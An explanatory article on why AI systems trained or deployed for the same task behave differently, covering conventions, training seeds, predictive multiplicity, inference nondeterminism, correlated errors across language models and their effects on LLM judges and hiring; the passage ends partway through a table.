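# Divergence between AI systems: whether it is inherent in multi-agent deployment, and whether to manage or eliminate it

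## What does it mean for AI systems to diverge?

Divergence between AI systems is any difference in how they behave when they face the same situation. For example, suppose an ambulance comes up behind two self-driving cars on the same road. One car pulls over to the right, as American drivers learn to do, while the other pulls over to the left, following the Indian rule. The ambulance could pass if both cars pulled over to the same side, but they block the road because they choose different sides.

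Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) simulated a version of this case in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They took two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model now several generations old, and gave one extra training on American driving rules and the other extra training on Indian ones. A separate model described each traffic scene to both, and each then chose an action. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. Training each model for its own country therefore made the pair fail more often, but the researchers built in the conflict on purpose, so the results don't measure how often real vehicles would encounter it.

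AI systems can diverge without any difference in training. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) gave two agents (AI systems that take actions in pursuit of a goal) partial maps of the same maze and asked them to agree on a route. In one exchange, both agents ran on the same model, xAI's Grok-3, but one wrote positions as (row, column) and the other read them as (column, row). The start at (1,1) and the goal at (5,5) are the same in either order, so the opening messages did not reveal the mismatch.

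Divergence also has plainer causes, including randomness and the software around the model. Large language models (LLMs) pick their words partly at random, so an agent may act differently under identical conditions, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) note in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*. *Measuring Harness-Induced Belief Divergence in Multi-Step LLM Agents* (2026) keeps the model, task and random seed fixed and changes only the harness, the program that feeds the model information and carries out its actions. It then compares the model's reports on its progress, the risks ahead and the best next step.

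### Five things that can diverge

The two cars differ over a convention. Systems can also differ in their factual answers, their errors, their value priorities and the goals people set for them. A remedy for one kind of difference may have no effect on another.

Two AI systems diverge on a factual question when they give incompatible answers, of which at most one is right. In the maze task, one agent may report that a cell is open while the other reports a wall, and anyone with the full map can check which is correct.

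Two systems with the same score can fail on different cases, so their errors need to be compared as well as their scores. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) compared people with image-recognition networks on the same pictures. The networks tended to fail on the same pictures as one another, well beyond chance, but in two of the three experiments their errors overlapped with people's about as much as chance would produce. Those networks are old, but the distinction between scores and errors applies to any pair of systems, because a second system can catch the first one's mistake only if it does not make the same mistake.

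Differences in value priorities are harder to settle, because there is no map to check them against. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models from four developers requests that set two legitimate values against each other. In one, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising that a move to the cloud will definitely save 50% on IT costs, with no caveats. A model can do the task as asked or protect the business from a bad decision. Another user wants a thrilling story about two 14-year-old shoplifters, with no moral at the end. The researchers scored how strongly each response favoured each value, and found substantial divergence across most of the models in over 70,000 of more than 300,000 scenarios. They designed the scenarios to force a trade-off, so that share does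 not apply to everyday requests.

AI systems can also make the same decision while holding different values. *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient* (2026) models a group of agents that decide whether to keep or remove a post, and records each agent's reasons separately from its decision. Two agents may both decide to remove the post, but for reasons that would lead them to disagree about the next one.

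A convention is an arbitrary way of acting that works only if all parties follow the same one. Which side of the road to drive on and the order in which to write coordinates are conventions, and when two parties follow different ones, neither is mistaken. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across company boundaries, describes a commercial form of the problem, in which two parties use the same field names, status flags or units but mean different things by them in practice. One firm's agent might mark an order "delivered" when it leaves the warehouse, and another's when the customer signs for it.

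Finally, agents may have different goals because they act for different principals, meaning the people or organisations they represent. An agent buying steel for one firm and an agent selling it for another can share every fact and convention and still seek different prices. Hammond and colleagues use "miscoordination" for failures between agents with the same goal, as in the ambulance case, and "conflict" for failures between agents with different goals. In their account, an agent that serves its principal faithfully can still end up in conflict because the principals' interests diverge.

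Real disagreements often mix these kinds. When two moderation systems disagree about a post, one may have misread a sarcastic sentence, or the two may weigh free expression against safety differently. An observer who sees only the decisions "keep" and "remove" cannot tell which of these caused the disagreement.

### Where the systems meet, or fail to meet

How much a difference between AI systems matters, and to whom, depends on who runs them. In the simplest setting, a single organisation runs a team of agents. Reid and colleagues describe an HR agent that processes a new employee, an IT agent that grants access to computers and a finance agent that sets up payroll. If these agents work from different start dates, the organisation bears the consequences. It is also well placed to fix the problem, since it chooses the models, writes the instructions and can test the whole team before deployment.

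The same organisation may want some divergence. Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models can fail on the same inputs, and that agents can reinforce one another's errors when they should be evaluating them independently. Agents with the same owner may also have different goals. For example, a department's agent can pursue the department's targets at the expense of the firm's.

When agents of different owners meet, as when a buyer's agent negotiates with a supplier's, they need to agree on one outcome, such as a price or a delivery date, and often nobody has the authority to impose it on both. Davidson and colleagues point out that no one can write a communication protocol in advance for every situation, and that nobody could enforce even a good protocol when several parties control the agents. The agents then have to establish common ground as they interact, and unnoticed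 differences in convention can leave them unable to work together at all. Their goals also normally differ, because each owner wants its agent to represent its own interests.

In a third setting, the systems never interact. Many organisations use separate systems for the same kind of decision, such as which posts to remove or whom to interview. Nobody needs those systems to coordinate, but the people affected by the decisions notice when they differ. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, ran more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences through seven systems that detect hate speech. For hateful sentences about "woke people", the average score on a scale from 0 to 1 ranged from 0.417 with OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 with Mistral's. Part of this gap may come from the scales, since the tools do not all define their scores in the same way, and a platform still has to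 choose the score at which it removes a post. But if one platform removes a post and another keeps an identical one, moderation looks arbitrary, and some groups get less protection than others depending on which tool a platform bought.

Uniformity can also hurt people. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) gives hiring and lending as cases where similar systems may lead many institutions to disadvantage the same groups. An applicant wrongly rejected by one bank's model has a real second chance only if the next bank's model works differently.

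### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of divergence is the agreement rate, the share of cases on which two systems give the same answer. The raw rate is hard to interpret because two accurate systems will often agree just by both being right. It must be compared with the agreement expected by chance.

Take yes/no questions, and two systems that answer correctly with probabilities p1 and p2. Suppose also that the two are independent, so that knowing whether one system got a question right tells you nothing about the other. Both are right with probability p1p2. Both are wrong with probability (1 − p1)(1 − p2), and on a yes/no question two wrong answers must be the same answer. The expected agreement is the sum:

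p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2)

For two systems that are each 80% accurate, the four possible outcomes are:

| | System B right | System B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **System A right** | 0.64 (agree) | 0.16 (disagree) |
| **System A wrong** | 0.16 (disagree) | 0.04 (agree) |

Suppose two AI systems answer the same yes-or-no questions, each with 80% accuracy and independent errors. They are both right on 64% of the questions and both wrong on 4%, so they are expected to agree on 68% and disagree on 32%. If each is 95% accurate, expected disagreement falls to 9.5%.

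Real systems need not be independent. If the two 80% systems never erred on the same question, they would disagree on 40% of questions; if they always erred together, they would never disagree. Geirhos and colleagues place a pair on this range with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that the systems' results overlap only as much as expected by chance, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same cases. If the two 80% systems agreed on 84% of questions, kappa would be (0.84 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.5.

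*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) explains that kappa is undefined when both systems are perfect, because the formula then divides by zero, and that it cannot be high when the two accuracies are far apart. A system that is right 95% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time can agree on at most 65% of yes/no questions, and they would be expected to agree on 59% by chance, so kappa cannot rise above about 0.15 however similar their methods are. With more than two possible answers, the formula no longer measures agreement on the answer itself, because two systems can give different wrong answers.

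Independence is an assumption about how unrelated systems would behave, which statisticians call a null model. Jo and colleagues argue that an analyst's conclusions depend on the choice of null model. For instance, if the same questions are hard for every system, the systems can agree more often than independence would predict, even with no other link between them.

Value questions may have no correct answer, in which case p1 and p2 have no meaning, but the agreement rate can still be measured. Zhang and colleagues had three models judge whether 5,000 responses complied with OpenAI's model specification, the company's written account of how its models should behave. Pairs of judges agreed between 67.5% and 76.8% of the time. One can estimate chance agreement by replacing accuracy with how often each judge flags a response as non-compliant. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1% and OpenAI's o3 flagged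 35.5%, so two judges flagging independently at those rates would agree about 51% of the time. That pair actually agreed 67.5% of the time, which is better than chance but much less than if they interpreted the specification the same way.

### Three claims and four responses

Some of the writing on multi-agent systems does not separate the claims that divergence is to be expected, that it is harmful, and that somebody should do something about it. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a paper on how organisations should govern the identities of AI agents, makes all three in one passage. It calls coordination failures between agents "structural rather than incidental", warns that incompatible European, American and Chinese rules will clash at machine speed once developers encode them in agents' goals, and says that current identity-management frameworks have no mechanism for governing such clashes.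 *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) similarly moves from a list of ways agents can differ to the risks those differences could create.

Each claim can be true without the others. Two systems that are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, will disagree on about a third of yes/no questions. That is expected, and may be welcome if a person then reviews those questions. A clash over coordinate order does harm, but one clear sentence at the start could have prevented it. Even when divergence does harm, that does not settle what to do, because remedies have drawbacks. Putting every lender on one model would end the inconsistency between lenders, but anyone the model wrongly rejected would then be rejected by all of them.

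The claims also require different evidence. Whether to expect divergence depends on how developers train systems and where organisations deploy them. Assessing its harm requires comparing it with the harm that sameness would have done in the same setting. Justifying action requires comparing the four available responses.

Eliminating divergence means making the systems behave alike, for example by putting everyone on one model or training all models to one rule. Tolerating it means leaving the systems as they are and accepting the results. Managing it means keeping the systems different while limiting the effects of their differences. For example, a protocol can fix the meaning of a field name, a rule can determine whose agent decides, and escalation can pass the case to a human or a higher authority. Using divergence as a check means treating a disagreement as a sign that at least one system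 may be wrong and that the case deserves a closer look. Escalation can also be used for this, but its aim is then to find an error, rather than mainly to get a decision.

In the ambulance case, training both cars to pull right would eliminate the divergence, while having one car signal which side it will take would manage it. Comparing the cars' choices to check for errors would reveal very little, because choosing different sides is no evidence that either car misread the road.

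Disagreement carries more information when the question has a right answer and the systems err independently. *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026) studies triage systems in which a split between agents triggers human oversight, and warns that this signal becomes less reliable as the agents become more correlated. *Preserving Disagreement* (2026) accepts convergence as the goal when agents debate a fact, but finds that agents debating policy from different value perspectives can reach an artificial consensus, partly because one model plays every role. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) uses the pattern of disagreement among content-moderation agents to predict when a case may benefit from review by people with differing views, without assuming that a split among the agents mirrors a split among those people.

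## Why do AI systems trained for the same job end up different?

Training an AI system means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, until it does well on a set of examples. Many different parameter settings can do equally well, and training produces only one of them. When people use two systems that passed the same tests on cases that neither the examples nor the tests covered, the systems may behave differently, because nothing in their training forced them to behave alike.

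D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, illustrate this with an epidemic forecast. They use a standard model in which each person is susceptible, infected or recovered. It has two unknown numbers, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection, D. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate

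β − 1/D

Early case counts determine this rate but not β and D separately. Suppose one disease lasts a day and has a transmission rate of 1.1 a day, while another lasts 20 days and has a rate of 0.15. Cases of both grow at a rate of 0.1 a day at first, so the early counts look the same. But in the model, the first epidemic peaks with about 0.4% of the population infected at once, and the second with about 30%. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early data, they got widely different forecasts just by changing the initial guess for D.

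D'Amour and colleagues call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that perform about equally well on held-out data, which the developer takes from the same source as the training data and sets aside for testing. Underspecification produces models with different defects, whereas in a more familiar problem the data mislead every model in the same way. For the latter, they cite a skin-cancer network that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around suspicious lesions. Because the ink helps any network predict the labels in that data, retraining would probably reproduce the defect.

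### Fifty networks with different seeds

To test for underspecification, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, an image-recognition network, changing only the random seed. The seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it affects details such as the parameters' initial values. The copies scored nearly the same on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, averaging 75.9% accuracy with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points.

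The researchers then gave the networks harder pictures. On heavily pixelated photographs, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied settings and positions, pairs of networks disagreed on 50.9% of the pictures, compared with 24.5% of the ImageNet pictures that show the same classes of object.

Part of that increase comes from the difficulty of ObjectNet, where the networks averaged only 25.9% accuracy and so had much more room to disagree. Changing the seed produced a lot of divergence, but the networks still had many errors in common. An average pair gave the same answer on 49.1% of the pictures and could both be right on at most 25.9%, so they gave the same wrong answer on at least 23%.

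A larger network, pretrained on a much bigger image collection, showed the same pattern with less disagreement. Thirty versions of it that differed only in their final round of training disagreed on 6.4% of ImageNet pictures and 25.3% of ObjectNet pictures.

The same study found that language models with similar scores can rely on different stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, five times from scratch, then trained 20 copies of each version to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models closely matched human ratings, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured how strongly each model associated professions such as "doctor" with women or men. The correlation between these associations and the actual share of women in each profession in the United States ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the model. This difference was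 barely detectable from the models' scores on the sentence-rating task.

### Equally accurate models, different decisions

Models can conflict even on familiar data. In 2001 the statistician Leo Breiman raised the concern that equally good models could explain the same data differently. He called this the "Rashomon effect", after a film whose witnesses give incompatible accounts of the same event. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) applies the idea to decisions about individuals. A problem has predictive multiplicity if several models perform almost equally well on it but make conflicting predictions.

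Their simplest example has 100 cases, each described by two yes/no features. The right answer is "yes" when exactly one feature is present. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, cannot represent that rule, so the best it can do is get three of the four groups right. Four classifiers achieve this, and each gets a different group wrong:

| Group (25 cases each) | Right answer | A | B | C | D |
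|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | No | No | No | No | **Yes** |
| Second feature only | Yes | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| First feature only | Yes | Yes | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| Both features | No | **Yes** | No | No | No |

All four classifiers are 75% accurate, but any two disagree on 50 of the 100 cases. There is no reason to prefer one based on accuracy, yet the choice could change the answer in every case.

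Marx and colleagues also looked for conflicts in COMPAS, a dataset used to study predictions of whether defendants will reoffend. A model 1% less accurate than the best one disagreed with it on over 17% of people. Across all the models within that margin, the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers used an optimisation program to search for the models that conflicted most. Two developers who each trained a model in the ordinary way might see much less disagreement.

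Such conflicts make it hard to justify a decision to the person it affects. Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask why someone should accept being refused a loan that an equally accurate model would have approved. They trace the conflict to choices throughout development, including which features, training examples and random seed to use. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) finds the same problem in medical models, where the random seed can determine the predictions for some patients. It also notes that conflicts between models can expose errors that would otherwise go unnoticed.

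### How much of the argument is proved?

Equally good models can differ, and the four classifiers above prove it for one small problem. D'Amour and colleagues prove it more generally for a simplified neural network whose first layer is random. As the network and its training data grow in proportion, two random first layers lead to the same error on familiar data, yet the resulting models' predictions differ almost as much as that error rate allows. An adversary can find a small change to the inputs that triples one model's error and barely affects the other's. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) cites a broader result by Paes and colleagues (2023) that multiplicity is inevitable when data are finite. That result shows that competing models exist, but not that two developers will build models that conflict.

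In practice, deployed systems meet cases that their training did not settle. D'Amour and colleagues give the medical example of a network that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, which a clinic may take with a type of camera that was absent from the training data. They trained ten versions of the network with different random starting values and found that performance varied more on an unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. Two versions whose confidence levels were about equally reliable on the four familiar cameras differed clearly on the new one.

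How much the models will differ is a separate matter. On yes/no questions there is a ceiling, because two models can disagree only when one of them is wrong. If the best model has error rate R and a competitor's error rate is at most ε higher, then

disagreement ≤ R + (R + ε) = 2R + ε

The four classifiers reach this limit, since each is wrong on 25% of cases and each pair disagrees on 50%. If R is 2% and ε is 1%, disagreement cannot exceed 5%. Marx and colleagues prove this bound for the training data, and the same reasoning works for any set of cases on which both error rates are known. But low error on familiar cases doesn't limit disagreement on unfamiliar ones.

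The bound falls as accuracy rises, but actual disagreement need not fall with it. Black and colleagues compare a straight boundary that classifies 75% of cases correctly with a winding one that reaches 92%. Models with the straight boundary could disagree on more cases in principle, but training may produce almost the same line every time. The winding boundary has more places where a small change in training could move it across a case. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* found that agreement rose with accuracy in its medical models, so whether higher accuracy reduces disagreement seems to depend on the problem.

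There is also no useful general minimum, because finite data can make models fail together. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, separate errors that come from the random seed from errors that come from the sample of training data. Suppose a group of qualified applicants makes up a proportion p of the population. A random training set of n people contains nobody from that group with probability

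(1 − p)^n

If a group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample of 100 people will include no one from it about 37% of the time. Every model trained on that sample lacks evidence about the group, so they may all reject the same qualified person. Retraining with a new seed helps when the old seed caused the error, but it would do little here because the developer needs more data. Some divergence between systems is therefore to be expected, but researchers have to measure how much.

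### Language models trained more than once

Few studies compare large language models trained from different random seeds, because repeated training is expensive (*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, 2025). The most controlled evidence comes from small models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released 45 training runs of one model family, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters.

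Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used some of these runs to track how similar models become during training. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The researchers compared two models' probabilities, p and q, with a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

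KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(s) log [p(s) / q(s)]

The sum runs over all tokens s, and the result is zero when the two models give every token the same probability.

The models all began by giving every token about the same probability. They became more alike between roughly steps 16 and 256 of training, as they learned how common each word is. They then diverged sharply until about step 2,000, as they began to use the context of a sentence. Each model kept getting better at predicting text while they diverged.

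After that, the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest mostly did not. Models with different seeds came to agree well on frequent words and on grammatical words such as "the", but less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens they ended up further apart than before training. This fits the argument about unsettled cases, since training offers fewer examples of rare tokens. However, the models are tiny by today's standards, and the experiment compares their predictions rather than their decisions in a practical task.

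Seeds also matter in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model to a task. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, with five seeds per task. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, average accuracy was 85% and pairs of models gave the same answer 94.8% of the time, so changing the seed altered about one answer in 20. If the models' errors were independent, pairs would agree on about 75%. On COPA, which asks for the more plausible of two causes or effects, average accuracy was 73.2% and pairs agreed on only 67.6%, compared with about 61% if their errors were independent.

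More recent work finds that this variation is large enough to distort comparisons between training methods. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds and had each model always choose its most probable next token. Scores varied between runs about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest. A developer who compares two recipes by training one model with each could therefore mistake the effect of a seed for that of a recipe.

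### What happens after pretraining

Commercial language models differ in much more than their seeds. After pretraining a model on large amounts of text, a developer usually trains it on examples of good answers. People or other AI systems then compare pairs of its answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. If one developer's raters prefer brief, blunt replies and another's prefer careful ones with caveats, the two models will learn different habits. The extra training on driving rules had this effect in the ambulance case.

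AI systems used as raters can also disagree about the right answer, as Zhang and colleagues' three judges did. A developer who trained on one judge's verdicts would reward some answers that another judge would have rejected. A shared specification narrows the range of acceptable behaviour, but somebody still has to interpret it, and models trained to the same specification can disagree.

Chance also affects models at this stage. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* studies cognitive biases in language models, which are systematic errors of judgement like those psychologists find in people. It repeats models' instruction training on the original data with three different seeds, which affect the order of the examples and the initial values of some parameters. This gives an estimate of how much a model's biases vary by chance, which is needed before attributing a difference to the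 training data.

Businesses that deploy a model add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message. Suppose two shops use the same model for customer service. One instructs it to approve refunds within 30 days, and the other instructs it to pass every refund request to a manager. The same request will get different replies, each following the policy that the shop chose.

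Tools change what an agent can find out and do. An agent that can look up today's exchange rate may give a different price from one that relies on its training data, even if both run on the same model. Differences in the harness around the model can have a similar effect.

Copies that start out identical can also diverge as they work. If one copy of an assistant stores a user's nut allergy in its memory, it will suggest different recipes from a new copy. Within a single task, an agent's earlier output becomes part of its later input. If it misreads a coordinate in its second message, it may plan the rest of the route around the mistake.

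Agents running on the same model may also receive instructions from different principals, and will then pursue different goals. Differences in principals, prompts, tools and memory would make deployed systems diverge even if training had only one possible result, so underspecification is only part of the reason to expect divergence.

### Why identical models give different answers

Two models with the same parameters can diverge even when they receive the same text, usually because the program running them picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities the model assigns. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) measured this effect by running nine models 20 times each on mathematics tests. The standard deviation of a model's scores across runs ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. Scores varied most on two competition tests with only 30 and 40 questions,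 where a single answer changes the score by about three points.

Setting a value called the temperature to zero makes the program choose the most probable token every time. This should remove the randomness, but the same request can still get different answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the remaining variation to the way computers round numbers.

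Suppose a computer can keep only three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,230, it gets 1,234 and rounds this back to 1,230, so adding another 4 still leaves 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,230, it gets 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result.

A server usually processes several users' requests together, in a batch. To work quickly, it may divide the additions differently for batches of different sizes, so the rounding errors in one person's answer depend on how many other people are using the server. Thinking Machines Lab traced the variation to batch size. The common explanation is that parallel parts of a chip finish in an unpredictable order, but the lab showed that the same matrix calculation, repeated on the same data, gave exactly the same result every time.

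These rounding differences are usually too small to affect the output. But when two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer continues from a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab gave a 235-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open-weight model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The responses included 80 different versions. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, which included Feynman's date of birth. They then diverged on how to describe his birthplace, with 992 continuing "Queens, New York" and eight "New York City". This first difference was only in wording, but if a model rated a right and a wrong answer almost equally likely, its choice between them could in principle vary in the same way.

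The laboratory then replaced the relevant calculations with versions that always add numbers in the same order, regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test on a smaller model, the time to process 1,000 requests rose from 26 seconds to 42, although the laboratory attributes much of the slowdown to software it had not yet optimised. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for running language models, builds on this method. The fix does not guarantee the same answer on a different type of chip or version of the software.

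### Which causes could engineers remove?

Engineers already try to reduce some differences between models because they cause practical problems. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) describes "churn", in which a company replaces a model and individual predictions change without becoming more accurate. These changes can disrupt other software that relies on the predictions. Fixing the random seed makes a training run easier to repeat, but the choice of seed is arbitrary, and another developer could choose a different one.

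Engineers can also make the competing models agree. In *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026) propose correcting training examples whose labels none of the good models can predict, fixing models that are biased on cases similar to the one in question, and adjusting pairs of models where they conflict. A developer can then train a single model on the reconciled predictions. These methods need labelled examples to check the models against, so they are better suited to predicting loan defaults than to answering questions about values.

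| Cause | What it affects | Could engineering remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed in training | Cases that the training data leave open | Yes, if everyone uses a copy of one trained model |
| Choice of training data and model design | Knowledge, skills and errors | Only if developers make the same choices, though methods like those of Haghighat and colleagues can reduce conflicts |
| Post-training data and feedback | Tone, refusals, value priorities and conventions | Partly, through shared data and rules, which still need interpretation |
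| System prompts | The system's role and the policies it follows | Yes, where one organisation writes the prompts, but the differences are often deliberate |
| Tools and surrounding software | The information an agent sees and the actions it can take | Largely, if the agents use the same tools and software |
| Memory and interaction history | Assumptions, plans and knowledge of the user | Partly, by sharing or erasing memory, which may lose useful information or expose private details |
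| Instructions from different principals | Goals | No, because the principals want different things |
| Random choice of tokens | Wording, and sometimes the answer itself | Yes, by always choosing the most probable token |
| Rounding that varies with batch size | Choices between almost equally probable tokens, and the text that follows | Yes, on the same hardware and software, at some cost in speed |

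## How different are today's models?

Models from different AI companies make many of the same mistakes, even though the companies train them on different data and fine-tune them in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. Most of the data came from two public leaderboards that record each model's answers to the same multiple-choice questions. Stanford University's leaderboard, HELM, had 71 models and 14,042 questions, and the one from the AI company Hugging Face had 349 models and 12,032 questions.

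To avoid counting agreement on right answers, the researchers looked only at questions both models in a pair got wrong. HELM questions have three wrong options, so two models choosing among them at random would match a third of the time. The average pair matched 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models choosing at random would match 13% of the time, and the average pair matched 42%.

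Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 both failed on about 22% of HELM questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two models.

Models from the same company made more similar errors, but accuracy mattered more. According to the researchers' regression on HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies would give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both got wrong. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, that would rise to about 74%. Coming from the same company would add only about two percentage points.

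Models may also choose the same wrong answer because it is tempting. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Shared errors may not explain the whole shortfall, since weaker models can also lower the score of a vote.

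How often models choose the same wrong answer varies a lot from question to question. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. Each question had nine wrong options, and if they had been chosen at random, about 23% of the models would have picked the most popular one. The actual shares were spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. On some questions all 37 models chose the same wrong answer, though the answer key may have been wrong on those questions.

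### Measuring similarity beyond accuracy

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. They developed chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA) because Cohen's kappa does not distinguish between different wrong answers. CAPA compares the answers themselves and accounts for each model's confidence in them.

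For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models give to each option o, then adds up the results:

agreement on one question = Σ p1(o) p2(o)

Agreement is how often two models would give the same answer if each picked an option at random using its own probabilities. Suppose one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and the other gives them 49% and 51%. Their top answers differ, but their agreement is 0.50. If the second model instead gives 99% and 1%, the top answers match, but agreement rises only to 0.51. A measure that used only the top answers would treat the first pair of models as completely different and the second pair as identical.

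CAPA averages this figure over all the questions and compares it with the agreement expected from independent models. If the models give the right answer average probabilities of p1 and p2, and every question has k options, the expected agreement is

p1p2 + (1 − p1)(1 − p2) / (k − 1)

The last part assumes that each model spreads its remaining probability evenly over the wrong options. With four options and p1 = p2 = 0.8, expected agreement is about 0.65. CAPA then adjusts for this expected agreement as kappa does.

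Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group. They compared only models from different developers, because a company may build one of its models from another. CAPA rose strongly with accuracy on both question sets. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. A preliminary analysis suggested that changing a network's basic design might not be enough to make models more diverse.

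Both studies used models that are now well out of date. Kim and colleagues' "latest" group, for example, included Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o mini. The studies show that the more accurate models of that period made more similar errors, but not how similar the errors of today's best models are.

### Effects on judging and hiring

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers. If both make the same mistake, the judge marks it as correct.

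Suppose a judge is right on 80% of four-option questions and grades a model that is right on 60%. Both are right on 55% of the questions and both are wrong on 15%. If their wrong answers match a third of the time, the judge will accept the model's answer on 55% + 5% = 60% of questions, which happens to be the model's true score. If their wrong answers match 60% of the time, as they did on average on HELM, the judge will accept 55% + 9% = 64%.

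Kim and colleagues found this kind of inflation on HELM, where judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company. They underrated more accurate models, because a judge that gets a question wrong cannot credit the right answer.

Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on the free-text answers of 39 models, without giving the judges the correct answers. One judge, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen2.5 model and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. Using a judge from another company therefore may not remove the bias.

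Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two had been less alike at the start. The researchers warn that this is a correlation, because nobody yet has a good way to make a model less similar to others without also making it less capable.

In hiring, shared errors can mean that every employer rejects the same people. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated some of the résumé-job pairs by hand. For two models from different companies, the correlation between their deviations from the human ratings was typically about 0.65. Errors in the human ratings may account for some of this correlation, because if a person rates an applicant too low, both models will appear to have rated the applicant too high.

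They then simulated firms that were all hiring for the same job, each interviewing its top quarter of applicants. With 20 firms choosing at random, the share of applicants who got no interview would be

(1 − 0.25)^20 ≈ 0.3%

When each firm used a randomly selected language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. If all the firms had used the same model, they would have interviewed the same people, and 75% of applicants would have got no interview. Using different models helped a lot, but much less than fully independent decisions would have. Some of the applicants who got no interview may have been poor candidates.

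The results changed when each firm could hire only one person. Successful applicants then got jobs they liked more, on average, if all firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants could choose among several offers. For the firms, sharing a model was the worst of the language-model arrangements because it made them least likely to hire the best applicants. Firms did best when each used one of five recent models from five different companies, even though those models were more alike than models selected at random. In this simulation, the benefit of more accurate models outweighed the harm from less diversity.

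### Are some questions just harder?

To see how much question difficulty alone can raise agreement between two models, suppose half the questions in a test are easy, and both models always get them right. The other half are hard, and each model gets 60% of them right, independently of the other.

| | Each model's accuracy | Both right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Easy half** | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
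| **Hard half** | 60% | 36% | 16% | 52% |
| **Whole test** | 80% | 68% | 8% | 76% |
| **Expected from 80% accuracy alone** | 80% | 64% | 4% | 68% |

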